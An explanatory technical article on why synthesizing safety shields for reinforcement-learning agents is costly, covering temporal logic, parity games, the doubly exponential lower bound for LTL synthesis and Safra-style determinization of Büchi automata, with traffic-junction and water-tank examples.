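# The computational cost of synthesizing shields for omega-regular objectives

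## What a shield has to compute, and where the costs arise

A shield is a program that restricts or corrects a learning agent's actions so that a formal specification holds. The specification might forbid a drone from hitting a building, or require a valve to stay open for three seconds once it opens. Engineers compute the shield in advance from the specification and a model of the agent's surroundings, with a proof that the specification holds for every behaviour the model allows. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed the idea in 2015 for reactive systems, programs that respond to inputs without terminating. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues extended it to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017).

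Most shields enforce specifications of the form "this never happens" and can be computed in time proportional to the size of a graph. Shields for specifications that also require progress, such as "every waiting car gets a green light eventually", take longer to compute. The synthesis procedure has to translate a formula into an automaton, combine the automaton with the model, and solve an infinite two-player game on the result. The automaton can be far larger than the formula, and the game is larger than both the automaton and the model.

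### The agent and the shield

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At every step it observes a state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to collect more reward in the long run. The standard model of its surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states with one initial state, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition.

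Nothing in this arrangement stops the agent from trying something disastrous, and exploring requires it to try actions whose effects it does not yet know. A large penalty for disasters helps somewhat, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent that has stopped exploring and acts on its best knowledge may pick an unsafe action.

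A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. Before the choice, it gives the agent a list of permitted actions. Alshiekh and colleagues call this preemptive shielding, and the later name is pre-shielding. After the choice, the shield lets a permitted action through and replaces a forbidden one, which is called post-posed shielding or post-shielding. Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, while post-shielding also works on a finished agent that nobody can inspect. The type of shielding hardly affects the cost of synthesis, because both types are constructed from the same game and the constructions differ only in the last step.

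An absolute guarantee requires removing the probabilities from the model. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a drone in a south-west wind. In one cell, the action "north" takes the drone north with probability *p* and into a building with probability 1 − *p*. In the two-player version of the model, the environment is an opponent that chooses between these outcomes, and it may choose the building every time. This is conservative because unlikely outcomes count as much as likely ones. The same article also describes shields that tolerate a small risk within a fixed number of steps, which require a different calculation. Both kinds of guarantee apply only to what the model represents, so a drone that is kept out of every state marked "collision" could still hit a wall that its camera fails to recognise.

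### Formulas and automata

The usual language for specifications is linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe infinite runs of a system. It adds four main operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- X *p* ("next") holds at a moment if *p* holds one step later.
- G *p* ("always") holds if *p* holds now and at every later moment.
- F *p* ("eventually") holds if *p* holds now or at some later moment.
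- *p* U *q* ("until") holds if *q* holds now or later and *p* holds at every moment before that.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a controller that opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. The formulas G(level > 0) and G(level < 100) require that the tank never runs dry or overflows. A third formula, G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), limits wear on the valve by requiring it to stay closed for two more steps after it closes. A matching formula covers opening.

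All of these are safety properties. Every violation of a safety property happens within finitely many steps, after which no continuation can repair it. "Answer every request within five steps" is also a safety property. No finite run can prove that a liveness property has been violated. For example, a drone that should eventually reach its destination may still arrive on the next step, even if it has not done so after a million steps. Real specifications tend to mix safety and liveness. The general term is omega-regular objective, which means any set of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognize. Every LTL formula describes one.

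A safety formula needs only a simple automaton, which reads the run step by step and enters an error state when the formula is violated. A violation of a liveness formula has no such moment, so the acceptance condition has to refer to the whole infinite run. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if it has some way of reading the run in which an accepting transition recurs forever. The automaton may be nondeterministic, with several possible next states on the same input, and it accepts if at least one sequence of choices meets this condition. This is a problem in a game, because the right choice may depend on moves the opponent has not made yet.

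Synthesis therefore usually uses a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one run on each input but needs a richer acceptance condition. In a deterministic parity automaton, each transition has a number, its priority, and the automaton accepts when the highest priority that recurs infinitely often is even. If the priorities along a run are 7, 5, and then 3 and 6 alternating forever, the automaton accepts, because 7 occurs only once and 6 is higher than 3. The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) states that nondeterministic Büchi automata and deterministic parity automata recognize the same sets of runs, the omega-regular ones. A Büchi condition is the special case of parity with priorities 1 and 2.

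### Games, winning regions and attractors

The games have two players, the system (here the agent with its shield) and the environment, who move a token along the edges of a finite graph. Each position belongs to one player, who picks the next edge when the token is there. Every position has an outgoing edge, so the play never ends. The system wins if the infinite play satisfies the objective. In a parity game, each edge has a priority, and the system wins if the highest priority seen infinitely often is even.

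A strategy specifies a player's move after every possible history. The winning region is the set of positions from which the system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. For omega-regular objectives, the environment can force the system to lose from every position outside this region.

Almost every algorithm for such games relies on the attractor. The attractor of a set *X* for a player contains the positions from which that player can force the play into *X*. The computation works backwards from *X*. It repeatedly adds each position where the player moves and at least one edge leads into the set collected so far, and each position where the opponent moves and every edge leads into that set, until there are no more positions to add. To avoid rescanning the whole graph in every round, Bertrand and colleagues keep a counter at each of the opponent's positions. The counter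 rises by one whenever an edge from that position is found to lead into the set, and the position joins the set when the counter reaches its number of outgoing edges. The procedure handles each edge once, so it runs in O(*m*) time on a game with *m* edges.

### The safety shield, step by step

With these pieces the algorithm of Alshiekh and colleagues is short.

1. Translate the safety formula into an automaton with an error state.
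2. Write an abstraction of the environment, again as an automaton. It describes which observations can follow which actions. It may be much coarser than the real MDP, and finite even where the MDP is infinite, but it has to include everything the real environment can do.
3. Build the product game, whose positions pair a state of the specification automaton with a state of the abstraction. In each round the environment picks an observation and the system then picks an action. A position is unsafe if the specification automaton is in its error state while the environment has kept to the abstraction. If the environment breaks the abstraction, the system wins by default, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model.
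4. Compute the environment's attractor to the unsafe positions and remove it. What remains is the winning region *W*.
5. At each position, permit exactly those actions that lead to a position in *W*.

For the water tank, the product has 602 positions, most of them winning. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. A level of 94 is itself safe, but once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to six litres may flow in and none may flow out, so the tank could overflow. The attractor computation finds this threshold automatically. Synthesis took less than a second for the tank and two seconds for a robot in a 9-by-9 grid with bombs and walls.

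The shield always allows at least one action, because by construction every position in *W* has a move that stays in *W* whatever the next observation is. It also blocks only the actions it must. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every blocked action, some environment consistent with the abstraction and the observations so far exists in which taking that action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards.

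The slowest step is computing one attractor, so synthesis takes time linear in the size of the product, which can still be long when the product is enormous. Könighofer and colleagues say current shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, partly because engineers can leave out every feature that doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature or a drone's destination. They still list computational effort among the drawbacks.

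### Why staying in the winning region stops being enough

An example is a traffic-light controller for a junction of *k* roads, each with 0 to 9 cars waiting. The lights have *k* + 1 phases, because either exactly one road has green or all have red. The two players, the controller and the environment, take turns. The controller sets the phase, and then the environment moves the traffic. One car leaves if any is waiting at the green light, cars leave only on green, and at most one new car arrives on each road. A position of the model records the queues, the phase and whose turn it is, so four roads give 10⁴ × 5 × 2 = 100,000 positions and eight roads give 10⁸ × 9 × 2 = 1.8 billion.

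The specification has two parts for each road *i*. The safety part, G(green*ᵢ* → X(green*ᵢ* ∨ red)), requires an all-red phase, written "red", between greens for different roads. The liveness part, G(waiting*ᵢ* → F green*ᵢ*), requires that every waiting road eventually gets a green.

The safety part alone is trivial. Each position already contains the phase, so synthesis only has to delete the edges that go directly from one green to another. The controller can always switch to red, so no position becomes a dead end and every position is in the winning region. The resulting safety shield allows a controller to show red to all roads forever, which is safe but lets no traffic through.

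Computing the winning region for the whole specification, liveness included, and blocking every action that leaves it does not rule out the all-red controller. From any position, the controller could still give each road a green phase in turn, with a red phase in between, so every position is winning for the full objective. The all-red controller therefore never leaves the winning region, even though it violates the specification by never giving any road a green phase.

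For a safety objective, a play that never leaves *W* never meets an unsafe position, so the shield can permit every move that stays in *W* and let the agent choose among them. For a liveness objective, any single delay is harmless, but delaying forever violates the objective. A set of permitted moves that depends only on the current position therefore cannot both allow every harmless delay and rule out endless delay. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak et al., 2025) identifies the same two obstacles: the permissive strategies a shield needs to interfere little are not easy to obtain for liveness objectives, and liveness is decided only in the infinite limit, while a shield at runtime sees a finite history.

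According to Könighofer and colleagues, however, blocking the dead ends can suffice if the agent is ε-greedy, meaning that with some fixed probability ε it ignores its policy and acts at random, because such an agent will eventually take the actions that progress requires. In the four-road junction, suppose an agent prefers all-red but picks one of the five phases at random in 5% of its decisions. While the lights are red, each road has a 1% chance of a green at every decision, so a driver waits about a hundred decisions on average, and the formula is satisfied with probability one. This no longer holds if exploration is switched off, which is common practice once training ends. To guarantee progress for any agent, a shield has to keep track of what is overdue and intervene at some point. The shields of Anand and colleagues do this, as do those in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for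 Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025).

### From the waiting cars to two priorities

Winning the game requires memory to keep track of what is overdue. Bertrand and colleagues illustrate this with a single position that has two loops, both of which the system must take infinitely often. A strategy that depends only on the current position takes the same loop every time and loses. Two memory states are enough to win, because the strategy can then alternate between the loops.

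The junction needs *k* memory states because a queue persists until its road gets a green light. This persistence makes "every waiting road is served eventually" equivalent to the simpler condition that each road *i* is empty or green infinitely often, written GF(¬waiting*ᵢ* ∨ green*ᵢ*). Suppose this condition holds and cars are waiting on road *i*. At some later moment the road is empty or green, and if it is empty, the light must have been green in the meantime for the queue to clear. Conversely, if every waiting road is served eventually, then at any moment road *i* is either already empty or will be green at some point, so it is empty or green infinitely often.

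The automaton can check the roads in a fixed cyclic order. In memory state *i* it checks whether road *i* is empty or green. If so, it moves on to the next road, and that transition has priority 2. Otherwise it stays in state *i*, with priority 1. The highest priority seen infinitely often is 2 exactly when the automaton moves on infinitely often. Because the order is cyclic, this happens exactly when every road meets its condition infinitely often. Two priorities therefore suffice, and the objective is a Büchi condition. The memory multiplies the number of positions by the number of roads, from 100,000 to 400,000 for four roads and from 1.8 billion to 14.4 billion for eight.

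The automaton needs much less memory because queues persist. If drivers could give up and turn round, the queue would no longer show whether a request was still unanswered, and the automaton would have to store the set of roads with open requests itself. There are 2*ᵏ* such sets, 16 for four roads and 256 for eight. A tool that translates the original formula without the model must also produce an automaton that stores this set, because the formula doesn't include the fact that queues persist. The way an engineer writes the objective can therefore matter as much as the algorithm that processes it.

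### Four costs

For an objective with liveness, the computation needed to synthesize a shield depends on the formula (length *ℓ*), its deterministic automaton (*q* states), the model of the environment (*s* positions) and the product game (*n* positions, *m* edges and *d* priorities). The values below are for the junction. The length *ℓ* counts every operator and proposition in the formula as first written, and the automaton is the circular one.

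| Quantity | Symbol | 4 roads | 8 roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula length | *ℓ* | 55 | 111 |
| Automaton states | *q* | 4 | 8 |
| Model positions | *s* | 100,000 | 1.8 billion |
| Game positions | *n* | 400,000 | 14.4 billion |
| Game edges (at most) | *m* | 3.72 million | 1.86 trillion |
| Priorities | *d* | 2 | 2 |

The formula is short enough to write by hand and grows by only 14 symbols per road. Its length *ℓ* matters because the number of states *q* after translation is doubly exponential in *ℓ* in the worst case. The junction needs only 4 states for 55 symbols, though getting down to 4 required an argument about queues.

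The model grows because each extra road multiplies the number of queue settings by ten, whatever the formula. Doubling the roads to eight multiplies the positions by 18,000. The edges grow even faster, since with eight roads the environment has up to 256 ways to add cars at each of its turns. In the product of the model and the automaton, *n* is at most *s* · *q*, and Bertrand and colleagues show that the edges grow by the same factor *q*. An automaton with a thousand states would therefore add far more positions and edges to the eight-road junction than to a toy example.

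The last step is solving the game. A safety objective takes O(*m*) time, as above. For a Büchi objective the textbook bound is O(*mn*), because the algorithm may repeat its attractor computations up to *n* times, each time on a smaller graph. For a parity objective with *d* priorities the classical recursive algorithm takes O(*m* · *n*^(*d*−1)), so each additional priority multiplies the bound by *n*. With the four-road numbers, O(*m*) means a few million steps and O(*mn*) about 1.5 trillion.

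These are worst cases, and the junction takes far less work than its worst case. The Büchi algorithm first computes the attractor to the transitions of priority 2. The controller can force one of these transitions within a few moves from every position, by switching to red and then to green for the road whose turn it is. The first attractor therefore covers the entire graph, which proves that every position is winning, and the algorithm stops after a single linear pass. A laptop can easily do this for four roads, but for eight roads the pass has to cover up to 1.86 trillion edges, and storing just one byte per position would take 14.4 gigabytes.

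## 1957 to 1992: why synthesis from temporal logic is doubly exponential

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method that turns a logical specification into a circuit. Montanari (2017), in *The Synthesis Problem*, traces the question to that year's Summer Institute of Symbolic Logic. The circuit receives an infinite sequence of inputs and must respond to each before it receives the next. Thomas, in a tutorial, describes a solution as a finite-state procedure whose outputs, paired with the inputs, satisfy the specification for every input sequence. Controlling the traffic lights is an instance of this problem, with arriving cars as inputs and phases as outputs.

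Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* uses the example of an arbiter, a circuit that shares one communication bus between two clients. It must never grant the bus to both at once, and it must eventually answer every request. A circuit that ignores the requests and alternates between the clients meets this specification.

### The first solution and its cost

Early work on the problem used S1S, a logic with variables for moments in time and for sets of moments. In S1S, the arbiter's requirement for client 1 is ∀*x* (R₁(*x*) → ∃*y* (*y* ≥ *x* ∧ G₁(*y*))). This means that for every moment *x* with a request from client 1, there is a moment *y*, no earlier than *x*, with a grant to client 1.

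Büchi and Landweber (1969), in *Solving sequential conditions by finite-state strategies*, solved Church's problem for all such formulas. Following an observation by McNaughton, they treated it as a two-player game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. They proved that one of the players always has a winning strategy that a finite automaton can carry out. In some other infinite games, neither player has a winning strategy, and the 1967 report version of the paper mentions examples constructed with the axiom of choice.

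An older method was to list all finite automata and test each one against the formula, but that search never ends if no solution exists. The theorem implies that the environment has a winning automaton in that case, so a program that searches for a solution and for a winning environment automaton at the same time always stops. Büchi and Landweber also give a more direct method. It translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, makes the automaton deterministic with a lemma of McNaughton's, and solves the resulting game. Most later algorithms use the same approach.

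The translation from S1S makes this method impractical. Finkbeiner explains that the translation follows the structure of the formula, with one operation on automata for each logical operator. An existential quantifier can make the automaton nondeterministic, and complementing it for a negation can then increase the number of states exponentially. Each alternation of quantifiers and negations can add another exponential, so no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the automaton's size for all formulas. Larry Stockmeyer concluded in his 1974 thesis that "any attempt to find an efficient algorithm for the problem is foredoomed".

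### Two exponentials

Amir Pnueli introduced LTL as a specification language in 1977. LTL has no quantifiers over sets, and translating it into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton involves only a single exponential blowup. In *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis*, Vardi dates this translation result to his work with Wolper in 1983.

According to *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011), two early attempts at synthesis from temporal logic only tested whether some run satisfies the formula, so they did not treat the environment as an adversary. For example, the rule G(green₁ ↔ X arrival₁) requires road 1 to have a green light exactly when a car will arrive there at the next step. Many runs satisfy this rule, but no controller can enforce it, because the controller would have to predict the traffic.

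In 1989, Pnueli and Rosner treated the environment as an opponent. Their algorithm builds a Büchi automaton and converts it into a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has a more general acceptance condition than a parity automaton. *Reactive Synthesis* (Khalimov, 2018) describes the same construction with a parity automaton. For a formula of length *ℓ*, the complexity is derived as follows.

1. The nondeterministic Büchi automaton guesses at every step which subformulas hold from that moment on, and checks each guess against the current letter and the next guess. If X *p* is in the guess, *p* must be in the next one. If *p* U *q* is in the guess, then either *q* holds now, or *p* holds now and *p* U *q* must be in the next guess. The acceptance condition rules out runs that postpone *q* forever. A formula of length *ℓ* has at most *ℓ* subformulas and therefore at most 2^*ℓ* sets of them,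 so the automaton has *N* = 2^O(*ℓ*) states.
2. A deterministic automaton cannot guess, so it has to keep track of all the states that the nondeterministic one might be in. There are 2^*N* sets of *N* states. Infinite words need some extra bookkeeping, which brings the number to 2^O(*N* log *N*) in the construction that Safra published in 1988. With *N* = 2^O(*ℓ*), this is 2^(2^O(*ℓ*)).
3. The game has *n* = 2^(2^O(*ℓ*)) positions and *d* = 2^O(*ℓ*) priorities. The classical algorithm takes roughly *n*^*d* steps. Raising *n* to the power *d* multiplies the exponent 2^O(*ℓ*) by another 2^O(*ℓ*), and the product is again 2^O(*ℓ*). The total therefore stays at 2^(2^O(*ℓ*)).

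Both exponentials come from the automaton, and solving the game does not add a third, even with a slow algorithm. The bound can be far larger than the automaton's real size. The formula for the four-road junction has 55 symbols, which gives a bound of 2^(2^55), a number with roughly 10^16 digits, while the automaton from the argument about queues has 4 states.

### Why a game needs a deterministic automaton

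Every run satisfies the objective "a car arrives on road 1 at some point, or none ever does", so the system should not be able to lose. But a nondeterministic automaton for this objective might split at the start into one branch that accepts runs with an arrival and another that accepts runs without one. If this automaton is part of the game, a player has to choose the branch, and the only sensible candidate is the system. The system then loses whichever branch it chooses, because the environment can keep the road empty forever if the system chose the branch for an arrival, and can send a car if it chose the other.

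A deterministic automaton has no such choice. As Finkbeiner states the requirement, every sequence of choices by the two players must result in a unique play.

Model checking, which tests a finished controller against a formula, avoids the problem. The algorithm translates the negation of the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, combines it with the controller and looks for a single accepted run, which would be a violation. The same search picks both the inputs and the automaton's guesses, so it can make the guesses fit the inputs. It can also generate the states of the automaton as it needs them, without storing them all. LTL model checking therefore needs only polynomial space. (Random transitions cause similar trouble to an opponent's moves, so Markov decision processes need automata with restricted nondeterminism too.)

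### Remembering which blocks have appeared

The calculation above gives only an upper bound. Kupferman and Vardi (2005), in *From Linear Time to Branching Time*, rule out a translation to much smaller deterministic automata, using a language that goes back to work by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer in 1981. Each word in the language starts with a finite sequence of the letters 0, 1 and #, followed by a single $, a block of *n* bits, and then # forever. The block after the $ must also appear somewhere before the $, between two # signs.

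When a deterministic automaton has read everything up to the $, any of the 2^*n* possible blocks may come next, so its state must record which blocks have appeared. If two histories contain different sets of blocks, some block *w* appears in only one of them. If both histories led to the same state, the automaton would accept both or reject both after reading $, *w* and the endless #, and one of those results would be wrong. Each of the 2^(2^*n*) sets of blocks therefore needs its own state.

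The formula for the language is short. One part of it fixes the format after the $. The other part states that at some # sign, for each *i* from 1 to *n*, the letter *i* steps later equals the letter *i* steps after the $:

F(# ∧ ⋀*ᵢ* ((Xⁱ 0 ∧ G($ → Xⁱ 0)) ∨ (Xⁱ 1 ∧ G($ → Xⁱ 1))))

Here Xⁱ stands for *i* copies of X, so the length grows quadratically with *n*. A nondeterministic automaton needs far fewer states because it can guess which # sign to use and then remember just one block.

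Kupferman and Rosenberg later constructed variants with shorter formulas, including one whose length grows only linearly. Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) used the Spot library to compute the smallest deterministic Büchi automata for three families of such formulas. The last column of the table gives their results for the linear family. These automata also check the format of the word, so they have more states than the minimum in the third column.

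| *n* | Possible blocks | Minimum number of states, 2^(2^*n*) | Symbols in the formula of Kupferman and Vardi | States in the linear family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 34 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 61 | 82 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 92 | 2,240 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 127 | out of memory |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 166 | – |

For *n* = 3 the other two families needed 3,057 and 6,206 states, and they also ran out of memory at *n* = 4.

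A car park could have a rule similar to this language. Each car has an *n*-bit code, which a reader records at the entrance, and the exit barrier must open for a car if and only if its code has been recorded. With 5-bit codes, the controller needs one bit of memory per code, or 32 bits, which a program can easily store. An explicit automaton lists all 4.3 billion possible contents of those 32 bits as separate states. Much of the doubly exponential growth in this example comes from listing the states one by one, which a symbolic representation can sometimes avoid.

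Safety formulas can need equally large automata. If the barrier has to react within one step, the car-park rule is itself a safety property.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the worst case

A large automaton doesn't prove that synthesis is hard. In the block language with *n* = 3, for example, a system that writes all the letters can win by writing #000#$000 and then # forever. An algorithm that found this strategy directly wouldn't need the automaton. Proving that every algorithm is slow on some formulas requires encoding a hard computation in the formula. Bloem and colleagues cite Rosner's 1992 thesis for the lower bound, while Vardi's slides date it to 1990.

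The usual proof starts from an alternating Turing machine. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape of cells, and its configuration consists of the tape contents, the head position and the internal state. An alternating machine may have several possible next configurations. In some configurations it accepts if at least one of them leads to acceptance, and in others only if all of them do. This is a game in which the system makes the "at least one" choices and the environment makes the "all" choices. Alternating machines that use exponential space solve exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time.

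In the game for such a machine with 2^*n* cells and an input of length *n*, the system writes out the computation cell by cell, so one configuration takes 2^*n* steps. With each symbol it also writes the cell's number, which takes only *n* bits. Between configurations, the system or the environment picks the machine's next move, depending on the kind of choice. *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking* (2017) numbers cells in the same way for a harder problem, where the cell numbers have 2^*n* bits and need their own counter.

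Most of the rules are easy to write as short formulas. The first configuration must contain the input, the cell numbers must count up from 0 to 2^*n* − 1 and start again, and the machine must eventually accept. The rule that each configuration must follow from the one before is harder to express briefly. The new content of a cell depends on the old contents of that cell and its two neighbours, which appear about 2^*n* steps earlier, and a formula with 2^*n* copies of X would be exponentially long.

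The solution is to let the environment check the system's work with an extra input, a mark, which it may place once, right after the system has written a cell. The formula requires the marked symbol to be correct, given the cell with the same number in the previous configuration, that cell's neighbours and the chosen move. Comparing two cell numbers takes one condition per bit, as in the block formula, which uses the $ to compare two blocks. The system must write each symbol before it sees whether the environment marks it, so a strategy that writes a wrong symbol anywhere loses against an environment that marks that symbol. A strategy that writes only correct symbols wins only if the machine accepts. The system can therefore enforce the formula exactly when the machine accepts its input, and the formula's length is polynomial in *n*.

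Every problem in 2EXPTIME thus reduces to LTL synthesis in polynomial time. Together with the algorithm of Pnueli and Rosner, this makes LTL synthesis 2EXPTIME-complete. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems can be solved in doubly exponential time but not in singly exponential time. If an algorithm solved LTL synthesis in singly exponential time, the reduction would let it solve those problems in singly exponential time too, so no such algorithm exists. The argument does not rule out a smaller upper exponent, as in a running time of 2^(2^√*ℓ*).

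This lower bound is unconditional, whereas many others rest on unproven assumptions. A common one is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that no algorithm decides the satisfiability of Boolean formulas with *n* variables and three literals per clause in time 2^o(*n*). In October 2026 OpenAI released a manuscript, produced by its models, that claims to prove the hypothesis false. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, the scientists who proposed the hypothesis are among those OpenAI asked to examine the computer science results. If the proof is correct, lower bounds that assume the hypothesis lose their support, but the one for LTL synthesis would hold even if satisfiability had a polynomial-time algorithm.

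### Cost in the formula and cost in the model

The doubly exponential bound depends on the length of the formula. In Church's setting, this length is the only measure of the problem's size, because the environment may send any input at any time and the designer must write everything known about it into the formula. For a shield, the model of the environment is usually a separate input, and its size is measured separately.

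For a fixed formula, the numbers of automaton states *q* and priorities *d* are constants, so the classical bound for solving the game is polynomial in the size of the model. Doubling both the model's positions and its edges quadruples the bound for a Büchi objective, whatever the formula is. Kupferman and Vardi say that the size of the model is typically the largest factor in the computation required for model checking. The eight-road junction, with 1.8 billion model positions and 8 automaton states, suggests that the same can be true of shields.

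But a constant can still be too large. An automaton with 256 states, combined with a model of 100,000 positions, gives a game of up to 25.6 million positions, which is manageable. The formula for *n* = 5 has only 74 more symbols, but its automaton has 4.3 billion states, so the game can have up to about 430 trillion positions. An engineer can't tell from a formula's length which case applies and has to translate the formula to find out.

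The distinction between formula and model also depends on how the engineer describes the model. A few rules about queues and phases fully describe the eight-road junction, without listing its individual positions. Even safety objectives become hard when running time is measured against the length of this short description. *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (2021) proves this for specifications that consist of an initial condition and one "always" condition. The proof again encodes an alternating Turing machine, but this one has only polynomially many cells. The variables at a single moment can therefore hold the entire tape, and the formula needs no cell numbers. Such machines solve exactly the problems solvable in singly exponential time, so synthesizing a safety shield can take time exponential in the number of variables that describe its surroundings.

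All these bounds assume a single controller that sees every input. Finkbeiner recounts that Pnueli and Rosner found no algorithm can solve the synthesis problem in general for systems of several processes with separate inputs, even for two independent processes. There may likewise be no general algorithm for synthesizing separate shields for agents that cannot see each other's observations.

Khalimov doubts that complexity is the main reason engineers use synthesis less than model checking. He thinks the bigger problem is writing specifications, especially complete ones, since a synthesized system only does what its specification requires. Even specialists make mistakes in formulas. Tourneur and Duret-Lutz had to correct two of the published formula families before they could use them. In one, the condition that the last block must have appeared before was trivially true until they corrected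 it. This is probably less of a problem for a shield than for a fully synthesized controller, because a shield's specification only has to cover what must not go wrong, and the agent supplies the rest of the behaviour.

Bloem and colleagues write that the complexity result gave synthesis a reputation as "hopelessly intractable" and discouraged many practitioners from trying it on systems of any size. But they also note that for the objectives G *p*, F *p*, GF *p* and FG *p*, where *p* is a condition on single positions, an earlier algorithm solves the game in time quadratic in its size. Their own fragment, GR(1), extends this to combinations of many GF conditions. The junction's liveness objective is such a combination, with one GF condition for each road.

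## 1988 to 2020: turning the formula into a deterministic automaton

Objectives outside such fragments need a general method for making a nondeterministic Büchi automaton deterministic. McNaughton's 1966 method produces a deterministic automaton doubly exponential in *N*, the number of states of the original, and so up to triply exponential in the length of the formula. Safra's 1988 construction reduced this to doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which is unavoidable in the worst case. Later methods either build a smaller deterministic automaton, still doubly exponential in the worst case, or synthesize a controller without building one.

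### Why sets of states are not enough

For finite words, the subset construction makes a nondeterministic automaton deterministic by tracking the set of states the original could be in and accepting if the last set contains an accepting state.

On infinite words it fails even for FG *b*, "eventually always *b*", where *b* stands for a step at which the condition holds and *a* for a step at which it doesn't. A Büchi automaton for this objective has two states. It starts in state 0, where it can stay on either letter, and on *b* it can also move to state 1. State 1 is accepting and has a loop for *b* but no transition for *a*. Moving to state 1 is therefore a guess that only *b* will follow, and if the guess is too early, the run ends at the next *a*.

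The subset construction produces {0} at the start and after every a, and {0, 1} after every b. If {0, 1} counts as accepting, the new automaton wrongly accepts abab…, which contains infinitely many a's. State 1 is in the set after every b, but only because a new run has just reached it, and that run dies on the next a. The set records which states some run has reached, but not whether any single run keeps visiting the accepting state.

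No deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes this language. If one did, it would reach an accepting state after reading some number of b's. If one a and then only b's follow, the word still ends in b's forever, so the automaton must reach an accepting state again after finitely many steps. Repeating this produces a word with infinitely many a's that the automaton accepts.

A parity condition with priority 1 for a and priority 0 for b repairs this example, but changing the acceptance condition on the sets is not enough in general. Schewe (2009) points out in *Tighter Bounds for the Determinisation of Büchi Automata* that some Büchi automata have no deterministic equivalent with fewer than *N*^Ω(*N*) states, which is more than the number of sets.

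### Safra's trees

A state of Safra's automaton is a tree of sets. The root contains the set from the subset construction. A child contains those states of its parent that some run has reached by way of an accepting state since the parent last "succeeded", in a sense that step 5 below defines. On each letter the automaton updates the tree as follows, in the account by Piterman (2007), in *From Nondeterministic Büchi and Streett Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata*:

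1. Replace the set in every node by the set of its possible successors.
2. If a node's set now contains accepting states, create a new youngest child with exactly those states.
3. If two siblings contain the same state, keep it in the older one and remove it from the younger one and all its descendants.
4. Delete the nodes whose sets are empty.
5. If the children of a node together contain all its states, delete all its descendants and mark the node as successful.

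The automaton accepts if some node is never deleted after some point and succeeds infinitely often. This is a Rabin condition, which consists of pairs of events, one bad and one good. A run satisfies it if, for at least one pair, the bad event happens only finitely often and the good event happens infinitely often.

The two-state automaton for FG *b* is enough to see every step at work:

| Letter read | Tree after steps 1 and 2 | Tree after steps 3 to 5 |
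|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | root {0} |
| b | root {0, 1} with a new child {1} | unchanged |
| b | root {0, 1} with the old child {1} and a new child {1}; the old child has a new child {1} of its own | root {0, 1} with the old child {1}, which succeeds |
| a | root {0} with an empty child | root {0} |

On the second b, state 1 is in both children of the root. The older child keeps it, so the younger one becomes empty and disappears. If the younger child kept the state, a new node would replace the old one at every step, so no node would last. The older child now has a child whose set equals its own, so the older child succeeds.

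If the word continues with b's forever, the same child succeeds at every step and the automaton accepts. On abab… no node succeeds. On abbabb… the child succeeds once in each repetition of abb, but the next a deletes it, so the automaton rejects. The acceptance condition therefore has to require both that some node succeeds infinitely often and that the same node is deleted only finitely often.

When a node succeeds, every state in it is the end of a run that has visited an accepting state since the node's previous success. Infinitely many successes therefore produce infinitely many run segments, each containing an accepting state, which form an infinite, finitely branching tree. By König's lemma, this tree has an infinite branch, which is a single accepting run.

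Reading one letter can change a tree a lot. In one of Schewe's examples, with a seven-state automaton, the tree grows from seven nodes to fourteen after the second step and ends with five.

### How many trees there are

Every node contains at least one state that none of its children contains, so a tree has at most *N* nodes. There are at most 4^*N* tree shapes, *N*^*N* ways to name the nodes, *N*^*N* ways to choose the lowest node containing each state, and 3^*N* ways to mark each name as just succeeded, not in use, or neither. Multiplying these gives 12^*N* · *N*^(2*N*), the usual bound for Safra's construction.

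Safra's automaton has a Rabin condition, and converting *N* Rabin pairs into a parity condition multiplies the number of states by up to *N*² · *N*!, which is 363 million for *N* = 10. Piterman avoids this conversion by numbering the nodes by age, starting with the root. When a node disappears, the numbers of the younger nodes drop to fill the gap. A surviving node's number can only fall, so it eventually stops changing. Events at older nodes can then outrank events at younger ones, as a parity condition requires. In the example, the root is node 1 and its child is node 2. A success of the root has priority 4, deletion of the child has priority 3, a success of the child has priority 2, and any other step has priority 1. The automaton rejects abbabb… because priority 3 keeps recurring, and it accepts a word that ends in an infinite run of b's because every step eventually has priority 2. The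 automaton has at most 2*N*^*N* · *N*! states and 2*N* priorities.

Schewe dropped the names and kept only the shape of the tree and the sets, which he calls a history tree. If the Rabin condition refers to transitions, the deterministic automaton needs only history trees as states. Their number, hist(*N*), grows more slowly than (1.65*N*)^*N*. A two-state automaton has five history trees, and the one for FG *b* uses two of them. The Rabin condition can have up to 2^*N* − 1 pairs, or 1,023 for *N* = 10. For a parity condition with 2*N* priorities, Schewe adds a list of the nodes in order of creation, which brings the number of states to O((*N*!)²).

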